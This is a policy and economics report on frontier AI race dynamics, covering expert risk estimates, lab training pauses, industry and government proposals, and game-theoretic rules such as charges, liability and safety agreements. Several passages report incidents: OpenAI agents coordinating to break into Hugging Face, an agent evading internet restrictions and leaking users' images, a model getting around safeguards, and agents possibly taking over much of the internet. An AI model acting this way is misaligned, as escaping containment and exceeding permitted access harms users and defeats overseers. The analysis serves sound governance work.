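The broadest recent estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. The Anh Han, who led the work on the dilemma zone, is one of the paper's many co-authors.

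These percentages differ from the setback risk, which is for a firm that takes no precautions. They cover the whole industry over five years, count only the worst outcomes, and assume that firms take their usual precautions. A 21.5% risk over five years is roughly 4.7% a year, or about 1.2% a year for each of four laboratories if they contributed equally. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

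Company leaders have been less specific about the risks. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they become "very small" with the right choices, but he doesn't estimate how small. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how developers behave. The race model makes the same assumption, but a regulator would still need an estimate of the risk.

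Incidents provide some evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated during a cybersecurity test to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs of one kind of training were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune.

A firm that pauses for two weeks in a one-year race loses about 4% of its time, not everything it has gained. A firm that expected only incidents like this one would have little selfish reason to slow down, even if it expected several. The argument for caution at the frontier therefore depends on much worse accidents that have not happened yet, whose probability is hardest to estimate.

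### How close are the rivals, and what would they win?

The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so "a six-week delay is very substantial," Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also thinks these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

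If four firms of similar strength are racing and the speed advantage is 1.17, the formula for several competitors puts the upper boundary at about a 90% risk of ruin. Few people think a frontier project is that likely to ruin its owner, so the frontier seems unlikely to be in the compliance zone.

The prize is large but hard to value. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it could serve a market worth $30 trillion, and that it had two consecutive profitable quarters before going public. Such recent profits and large expectations suggest the early regime, in which the prize matters far more than income along the way. However, the $30 trillion estimate comes from a company that was selling shares, and it measures the potential revenue of an entire market, not what the winner of a race would earn.

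The race may also be less winner-takes-all than the model assumes. Anthropic was once well behind OpenAI and is now, by Karpf's account, beating it, so falling behind did not end its chances. A firm that could expect to do well in second place would have less reason to gamble. If the loser of a two-firm race kept a quarter of the prize, the upper boundary at a speed advantage of 1.17 would fall from 71% to about 49%. However, many people at the laboratories expect self-improving AI to make an early lead permanent, which would make the race winner-takes-all again.

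### Who would bear a disaster?

People outside AI companies would bear most of the harm from unsafe AI development. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. Incidents so far fit this pattern. For example, one OpenAI agent exploited a gap in the company's internet restrictions, reached public chatbot services and caused a leak of users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

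There is no usable estimate of how large the harm would be. Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is about 1% of a $30 trillion prize and would barely move the lower boundary, but it would move the boundary a lot if the prize were $1 trillion.

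The survey does not settle the matter either, because its examples of a catastrophe differ greatly in size. They include more than $100 billion in losses and more than a million deaths. If each person lost 40 years of life, valued at the $250,000 per year that Jones used, a million deaths would amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

Even so, the model can show how much harm would be enough. Let h be the harm that each setback does to outsiders, as a multiple of the total social prize, and N the number of firms. The earlier formula for the lower boundary then becomes

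p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + N × h)

At the rough 1.2% risk per laboratory, a 14-day wait among four firms would be worthwhile if a disaster's harm to outsiders equalled about half the value of the whole prize. A 60–90-day wait would be worthwhile if the harm were about 2.7 times the prize's value. Either level of harm seems plausible for an accident that killed millions of people.

These results overstate the benefit of waiting periods by assuming that they remove all the risk. In another respect they understate it, because the 1.2% counts only catastrophes and describes firms that already take some precautions. The calculation is too crude to prove that frontier AI companies are in the dilemma zone, but it suggests that short delays are easy to justify once effects on outsiders are included, and that the firms' own earnings might not justify them.

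### What have the companies asked for?

In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down if that became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They also said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

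Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress now, arguing that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, so capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to understand them. Amodei also argued that the Hugging Face incident showed how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them.

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom makes the same argument for pausing once a capable system exists.

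The plan had three steps, and each needs more cooperation than the one before:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
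3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI laboratory, wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need for pacing. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

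In November, Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one, and an agency could block the training of models whose safeguards lagged behind their capabilities. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. They said shared standards would keep companies that are more cautious from falling behind, according to 凤凰网.

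Parekh points out that OpenAI's proposal has no enforcer. It also lacks a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI suggested using how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this is hard to compare between laboratories, 凤凰网 reported.

### A safety pact or a cartel?

Firms in the dilemma zone are likely to make requests like these, because it is the only zone where a firm wants everyone to take precautions but is unwilling to take them alone. Firms should oppose a safety rule in the innovation zone and have little need of one in the compliance zone.

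However, members of a cartel would also welcome a law that bound them all. Competing firms can often raise their profits by all producing less, but each is tempted to cheat. For the firms, this has the same structure as the dilemma zone, but their customers pay higher prices, and developer welfare doesn't include that loss. A company that is ahead has another reason to like a rule that slows everyone equally, because it would preserve the company's lead.

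Critics have made both points. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back, which is one reason Amodei's second step needs the government.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. Laws would require rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Evaluators with desks at the company would have no power to punish it, and if they earned far less than the staff around them, many would apply for jobs there. Karpf compares this to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

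Some evidence counts against the cartel explanation. Anthropic supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from California's SB 53, and the November proposals apply only near the frontier. This is evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but not against the charge that it wants to hold back its closest challengers. According to Parekh, Amodei would also let an agency stop Anthropic's own training runs, and does not want compliance with the rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A firm that only wanted protection would normally ask to be shielded from lawsuits. The call for legislation addresses Karpf's complaint that evaluators need the force of law, but does not specify who would pay them.

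According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they did not, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation in their own favour. In the lower three-quarters of the dilemma zone, honest firms would fail this test of sincerity too, because any firm that slows alone loses by it. A refusal would therefore prove little. A delay that hurt the firm would be better evidence of sincerity, since a firm that only wanted favourable regulation would have no reason to accept that loss.

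The most serious objection to a US rule is that, if it binds only American companies, it turns them into SAFE firms with an UNSAFE rival in China. Amodei accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI, a goal that is hard to combine with a long slowdown.

How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. Lifland estimates that a 60–90-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Those delays fit within a lead of six to twelve months, but a lead of three months would leave almost no room. A slowdown of many years would exceed all of these leads, which is why Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard for an international deal.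 Amodei instead wants tighter export controls to protect the lead, along with whatever cooperation China will accept. He welcomed the two governments' agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Have the laboratories slowed down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed particular steps by weeks, but it is doubtful that AI progress has slowed much.

| When | Company | What it delayed | Stated reason |
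|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and the hacking ability of an upcoming model |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents involving its own models |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | A model had got around safeguards to reach the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

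The first three delays followed incidents (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*; Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*; Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In the model's terms, a pause to clean up after an incident is closer to a setback than to a precaution. Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down in advance, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

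Anthropic has taken other steps that should put it at some disadvantage. It has paused public releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, according to Parekh. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do. By Karpf's test, that makes OpenAI look more serious than Anthropic, which went public in November.

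Delays may set AI companies back less than they appear to. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the company could quickly make up a delay of a few weeks. Fortune reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, just after the two-week pause. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once AI starts improving itself, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

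OpenAI's own rules show how competition weakens written commitments. The company had pledged to pause development if a model reached its "critical" level of risk, according to Nolan. In August, it found early signs that its Astra model might be at that level for hacking. By September 11, it had launched Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in between, so the launch does not prove that it broke the pledge, but the pause was short.

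The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. This is close to tit-for-tat, which does little to deter a careless rival in a short race.

Secrecy has made the pauses less useful. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed its own safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training for several weeks. OpenAI disclosed its September pause on November 30. A rival that learns of a pause only after it is over cannot respond by slowing down too, so the pauses lacked the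 visibility that, in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, would make restraint contagious.

Amodei believes that good conduct also spreads through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would work like imitation in the race model, except that firms would copy a careful rival because it attracts talent. The effect is strongest when the careful firm is in the lead, but Amodei concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the race. The only evidence for the effect is his own account.

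A pure Prisoner's Dilemma would produce no voluntary delays, so the delays suggest that other factors are involved. The firms may consider the risk high enough that they would stay careful if they trusted their rivals to do the same, as in the top quarter of the dilemma zone. They may also have chosen delays short enough to keep their competitive positions, or hoped to avoid harsher rules. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Each of these explanations would produce the same few weeks of delay, so the delays alone don't show which is correct.

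### Which kinds of AI work are in the zone?

Training frontier models and using them inside the company to build their successors is the activity most likely to be in the dilemma zone. The competing companies are closely matched, outsiders would bear most of the harm from a disaster, and the companies say they would rather have a common rule than slow down alone. A requirement that delays them by a few weeks or months would probably leave everyone better off, including the companies if they are right about the dangers. The case for a slowdown of many years is less certain, because it depends on how much harm a disaster would do and on whether China joins.

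Releasing a frontier model raises a slightly different problem. Every week of delay withholds benefits from customers, but release also gives criminals access. A model that is very good at hacking is probably in the dilemma zone, because a company that holds it back loses sales to a competitor that doesn't, while the victims of an attack are mostly people outside the company. A modest update to a model already on sale is more likely to be in the innovation zone.

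Most everyday products built on existing models, such as shopping assistants and tools for drafting letters, seem to belong in the innovation zone too. Their faults are usually cheap and easy to correct. If a company sold a useless assistant, it would lose its customers but the public would be little affected, so a law requiring months of tests would probably do more harm than good.

A narrow medical tool could be in any of the three zones. In an invented example, two firms are developing software that checks photographs of moles for cancer. Building it takes six months, and a full clinical trial takes another year, so skipping the trial makes a firm three times as fast. At a setback risk of 10%, the trial is worth the wait only if each setback would do patients almost three times as much harm as the tool is worth to everyone. Harm that large seems unlikely if doctors check every result,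 but quite possible if patients rely on the software and it misses cancers. If courts would make the firm pay for those missed cancers, it might insist on the trial even without a safety rule, which would put the tool in the compliance zone.

Races between governments may be in the dilemma zone with nobody to regulate them. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A national AI programme need not make a profit or satisfy a regulator, and a government that believes its survival is at stake may value winning more than any company would. Its precautions would depend on what it believed about its rival, which may be equally secretive.

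## Which rules restrain unsafe racing without stopping beneficial speed?

An ideal rule would make firms careful in the dilemma zone and leave them alone in the innovation zone. Under such a rule, at a speed advantage of 1.5 and with no harm to outsiders, firms would race only if the setback risk were at most 33%. Regulators rarely know the risk, so the most useful rules lead firms to stop near that point on their own. In the model, enforceable agreements and a charge on UNSAFE work come closest. Neither protects outsiders unless firms also pay for the harm they cause, which no firm could do after a catastrophe.

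### Punishing a careless rival

Firms can punish each other without a regulator, for instance by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, Han and colleagues modelled a firm that always takes precautions. If its rival skips them, the firm slows the rival for the rest of the race and loses some of its own speed in doing so.

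Suppose each firm loses the same amount of speed, a. If a is at least as large as s, neither firm ever finishes, so an UNSAFE firm gets nothing from racing a punisher. It can win a prize only against other UNSAFE firms. Punishers then prevail when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W)

or when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. That is the lower boundary of the dilemma zone, so SAFE behaviour beats UNSAFE behaviour throughout the zone.

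With a milder punishment, the UNSAFE firm still wins, but only after r = (W − a)/(s − a) rounds. Punishers then prevail when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

| Speed each firm loses (a) | Punishers prevail above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.4 | 41% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

*Setback risks calculated from the formulas for s = 1.5 and W = 100.*

In most social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender. In an AI race, it works even when it harms both equally, because a careful firm with an UNSAFE rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. But if punishment brings both firms to a standstill, nobody gets the product. And when every firm is careful, firms that would never punish do as well as punishers. Once these non-punishers are common enough, UNSAFE firms can return.

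Punishment causes over-regulation when it slows the punisher much less than its target. Suppose a punisher cuts its own speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and its UNSAFE rival's by 1, to 0.5. The punisher is then faster and wins the whole prize. At a setback risk of 10%, two UNSAFE firms would earn about 69 each per round, in the preprint's units, and two punishers only 51 each. But a punisher earns about 71 against an UNSAFE rival, which earns about 2. Punishers therefore spread through the innovation zone, although all firms would earn more without them.

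### Why rewards do less harm

Han and colleagues also let careful firms reward one another, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. A rewarder gives up x of its own speed to raise a careful partner's speed by y. Rewarders prevail over UNSAFE firms when

p_r > 1 − (1 + y − x)/(3s)

so the help must be worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. If x is 1.5 and y is 3, the threshold at a speed advantage of 1.5 falls from 78% to 44%.

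Rewards don't change behaviour in the innovation zone because rewarders die out. A SAFE firm that accepts rewards but gives none always earns more than a rewarder, so such firms replace the rewarders. At low risk, UNSAFE firms then replace these SAFE firms, as they would have without rewards. The same weakness limits rewards in the dilemma zone, where punishment reduced UNSAFE behaviour at least as much as rewards did, except when giving a reward slowed the rewarder a lot and sped up its partner by much more.

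The study recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. That advice does not carry over easily to governments. Competition cannot drive out a government that subsidises careful firms, so its subsidy would continue in the innovation zone. In the race model, subsidising every SAFE firm has the same effect on firms' choices as fining every UNSAFE firm the same amount, and it can be just as excessive.

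### Agreements that bind only those who sign

When risk is low, punishment that is easy to impose does damage because it falls on firms that never agreed to be careful. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation*, Han and colleagues let each firm offer, before a race, to take precautions throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both firms accept. If a firm signs and then goes UNSAFE, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A firm that refuses to sign can go UNSAFE without penalty, but firms that were willing to sign also go UNSAFE against it.

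That response to a refusal does most of the work, as a comparison of the payoffs shows. Two firms that sign earn B/(2W) each. If one is willing and the other refuses, both race and each earns s(1 − p_r) × B/(2W), which is also what two refusers earn. Willing firms therefore do better than refusers only when

B/(2W) > s(1 − p_r) × B/(2W)

or, once again, when the risk is above 1 − 1/s. A firm can no longer win the whole prize by refusing to be careful, so all that matters is whether a careful race or a fast one pays both firms better.

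The simulations used the standard short race with 100 firms and a speed advantage of 1.5. A firm that broke an agreement lost 1 unit of speed, and its rival lost either 0.3 or 1 unit by punishing it.

| Arrangement | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment for every UNSAFE firm, cost 0.3 | Too many careful firms in much of the zone | Mostly careful |
| Punishment for every UNSAFE firm, cost 1 | Firms race, as they should | UNSAFE firms common in much of the zone |
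| Punishment only for firms that sign, either cost | Firms decline to sign, and race | Mostly careful, with some cheats when the cost is 1 |

The results were similar when an institution did the punishing. A map in Han's *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) shows that, across a range of speed advantages, unconditional sanctions reduce beneficial innovation when risk is low, but sanctions tied to a commitment do not.

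The penalty still has to stop firms from signing and then cheating. If both firms lose 1 unit of speed, a cheat does better than a punisher at any risk below about 60%, by the same calculation as in the first table. A contract could impose a larger penalty. An excessive penalty does no harm in this arrangement, because a firm that intends to race does not have to sign. A regulator can therefore set a high penalty without knowing the risk, the speed advantage or the prize.

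However, agreements protect only the firms that make them. If each setback causes $80 million of public harm, the boundary for total welfare falls to 14%, but the firms still have no reason to sign an agreement below 33%.

The simulations also cover only two firms at a time. In a larger industry, a single firm that thought the risk was low could refuse to sign and set off a race among all the others. If the others stayed careful instead, that firm could win the prize.

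### A charge for the prize a firm takes

A regulator could instead charge UNSAFE firms directly. The following calculation is not in any of the published papers, but it uses the preprint's payoffs for a short race and leaves out ordinary income and the cost of precautions. Suppose every UNSAFE firm pays B/(2W) per round, which is what each firm earns when both are SAFE. In the $120 million race, that is $20 million a year.

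| Setback risk | Each firm, both SAFE | UNSAFE firm with a SAFE rival | Each firm, both UNSAFE | SAFE firm with an UNSAFE rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 4 | −8 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | −14 | −17 | 0 |

*Expected earnings in millions of dollars a year, after the charge.*

At 10%, going fast still pays better whatever the rival does, since 34 is more than 20 and 7 is more than 0. At 60% and 90%, staying careful pays better whatever the rival does. In general, a firm with a SAFE rival loses by going UNSAFE when

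(1 − p_r) × sB/W − B/(2W) < B/(2W)

and a firm with an UNSAFE rival loses by it when

(1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) − B/(2W) < 0

Both conditions reduce to p_r > 1 − 1/s. With the charge, developers therefore switch from UNSAFE to SAFE exactly at the lower boundary, whatever the speed advantage. The charge also removes the coordination problem at high risk, because a developer in an industry that starts out UNSAFE has a reason to switch even if no other developer does.

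The charge works because it makes a firm that leaves a SAFE race cover its rival's loss of $20 million a year. The firm then gains from leaving only when the time saved is worth more than the added risk.

The regulator could pass each charge on to the other firm. Two fast firms would then pay each other and keep their $27 million, and a careful firm beaten by a fast one would receive $20 million in compensation. In a race of five, however, no single charge suits every case, because a lone UNSAFE firm takes $32 million a year from its rivals, while the last to go UNSAFE takes only about $8 million.

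The regulator can set the charge without estimating the risk or the speed advantage, but it must know the value of the prize and how long a careful race would take. A mistake about either can make the charge too small or too large. At a speed advantage of 1.5, a charge half the right size leaves firms racing at risks of up to 56%, and one that is 75% too large stops them from racing however low the risk. This is a serious drawback at the frontier, where nobody knows the value of the prize.

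A share of the winnings would avoid estimating the prize. If the regulator took two-thirds of any prize won by an UNSAFE firm, SAFE behaviour would be risk-dominant when

B/(2W) > (1/3) × (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W)

which again gives 1 − 1/s. But two UNSAFE firms would each keep something, and the first to slow down would get nothing, so an industry that began UNSAFE could stay that way.

The regulator also has to catch offenders. If it catches only 40% of them, it must raise the charge from $20 million to $50 million a year to keep the expected payment the same. If it catches 25%, the charge must be $80 million a year, or $160 million over a two-year race, which is more than the prize.

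### When a firm cannot pay

A setback destroys everything an UNSAFE firm has gained, so a regulator that charges the firm afterwards may collect nothing. If only firms without a setback pay the $20 million, firms race at setback risks of up to 60% instead of 33%. Collecting the money in advance, as a deposit that careful firms get back, would solve this.

Covering harm to outsiders requires a further payment. If each setback does $80 million of damage over a two-year race, or $40 million a year, a 25% risk of a setback makes the expected harm $10 million a year. At that risk, an UNSAFE firm with a SAFE rival earns $45 million before any payment. The charge for the prize reduces this to $25 million, and the firm still races. Liability for the expected harm reduces it further to $15 million, which is less than the firm would earn by staying careful.

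Liability for the full harm would have this effect without anyone estimating the risk in advance, because a firm pays only if the accident happens. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. Without the charge for the prize, full liability in this example would stop the firms from racing when the risk is above 41%. If each firm had only $20 million to pay with, they would race at risks of up to 64%.

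The gap is much wider for a catastrophe that kills a million people, a loss of about $10 trillion by the earlier estimate. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Even if a company kept its whole value after such a disaster, which is hard to imagine, it could pay only a fraction of the damage. After an extinction, nobody would be left to collect damages. For the worst accidents, rules therefore have to take effect before the harm occurs.

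### How do real proposals compare?

The race model gives a rough test of the main proposals. The closer a rule's figure is to the one in the first row, the better the rule separates useful speed from harmful speed. A higher figure means firms still race when they should not, and a lower one means over-regulation.

| Rule | Firms race up to, with no outside harm | Firms race up to, with $80 million of harm per setback |
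|---|---|---|
| *Best boundary between all-UNSAFE and all-SAFE* | *33%* | *14%* |
| No rule | 78% | 78% |
| Licence that requires SAFE work | 0% | 0% |
| Full liability | 78% | 41% |
| Full liability and a charge for the prize | 33% | 18% |
| Windfall clause that takes 90% from every winner | 75% | 75% |
| Permission for enforceable agreements | 33% | 33% |
| Limit on speed | 2% | 2% |

*Calculated for two firms in a short race at s = 1.5, assuming perfect enforcement and firms that can pay. The windfall and speed-limit rows include ordinary income and the cost of precautions.*

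**Licensing.** A licence requirement stops unsafe work before an accident, so it is effective even if an accident would leave the firm unable to pay. But it also blocks beneficial speed, so it suits only work that is almost certainly above the lower boundary. Amodei's proposal to let an agency block the training of frontier models with weak safeguards is a form of licensing. A government could also require a deposit before granting a licence, so that it can collect a charge.

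The nearest US measure is the June 2026 executive order on early access to models for the government and some operators of critical infrastructure (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Even if the wait before release were compulsory, it would delay careful and careless firms alike, so it would hardly change which of them wins.

**Liability and insurance.** Compulsory insurance would make a firm pay for expected harm before an accident. It would help most with accidents that are common enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to cover. Premiums would have to fall when a firm took more precautions, or the firm would have no reason to take them. If insurers priced the risk well, a regulator could use their premiums to help judge which zone a race was in. For a disaster that has never happened, a premium would be little better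 than a guess, and harm above the policy's limit could go unpaid, as it does when a firm has too few assets.

Under a **windfall clause**, developers promise to share a large part of any enormous profit with society. If every winner gives up the same share, the prize shrinks by the same proportion for careful and careless firms, so their choice barely changes. Even a clause that took 90% would lower the upper boundary only from 78% to about 75%. A windfall clause could still be a fair way to distribute the gains. To affect safety, it would have to take more from firms that had skipped precautions, like the two-thirds share described earlier. Han and colleagues prefer safety agreements because firms can enforce them with ordinary contracts, whereas windfall clauses need substantial new legal mechanisms.

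**Permission to coordinate.** That preference doesn't take competition law into account. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that US antitrust law might prevent even a pause that outsiders verified. The four companies named in Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) already face a suit claiming that they coordinated to slow AI development, at a possible cost to paying subscribers.

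AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration thinks they want to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them limit development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In the dilemma zone, however, the two requests are consistent, because either regulation or an agreement among the companies could make them all careful.

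A broad antitrust exemption may not be necessary. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law offers several routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" test to qualifying research ventures and work on standards, weighing their benefits against any damage to competition. Gan's model supports treating agreements on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but it does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

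A narrow permission of this kind does fairly well in the race model, because firms would use it only when they gained more from a careful race. Permission to talk might be enough in the top quarter of the dilemma zone. In the rest of the zone, the law would also have to let firms write contracts with real penalties, because permission alone does not enforce an agreement. A regulator should still review each agreement, because firms that could raise prices by delaying a product might agree to slow down even in the innovation zone.

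If a speed limit prevents any firm from finishing sooner than a careful one would, an UNSAFE firm can no longer win by skipping precautions. Skipping them saves only their direct cost, so firms take precautions whenever the setback risk exceeds about 2%. Officials could check launch dates or the use of computing power, which may be easier than inspecting each precaution.

But a speed limit also removes all the benefit of moving fast. At a risk of 10%, it would cost each firm in the $120 million race $7 million a year, the same as compulsory tests. It therefore suits a dangerous race between a few laboratories but is a bad rule for shopping assistants. The common rule in Gan's model is such a limit on capability research.

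### The White House Accord

The main US agreement on frontier AI places no limit on speed. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

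1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the others and receives their reports.

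The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. It creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

The original text gave no dates, but in December the White House published a timetable it had agreed with the companies (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their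 work.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because a laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. In the model, audits can help only by increasing safety work or making it more productive. When Gan raised the share of computing power that three racing laboratories devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories raised their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. It was 4% when the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed.

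Making safety research 25% more productive had a similar result. If the laboratories had kept to their original speed, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to 63%. Instead they raised their capability research to 61%, and the probability fell only to 66%.

The first of these calculations probably exaggerates how much laboratories would speed up. It has them using 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for capability research, which leaves none for customers. That is possible only because Gan's model leaves out revenue from services. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since safer models make rushing less dangerous to the laboratory itself.

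Gan's conclusion also depends on treating safety and speed as separate choices. In the 2020 race model, choosing safety means moving more slowly, because precautions take time. An auditor who could hold every company to lengthy tests would slow them all and end the dilemma. Whether the accord slows any company therefore depends on what its controls require. Because the companies set their own minimum standards, a company could meet one that adds no delay and race exactly as before.

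The accord has the voluntary pledge that Han and colleagues simulated but not the penalty for breaking it, which they found essential. It also does not require companies to publish the audit results, so a rival may not learn that a company has broken its pledge. Internal checks are a weak substitute. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

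Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed. The regular meetings could lead to an agreement on pace if competition law allowed one. Such an agreement may be difficult to reach because Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, has questioned the companies' motives for seeking an exemption.

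## What has safety regulation done to speed and safety in practice?

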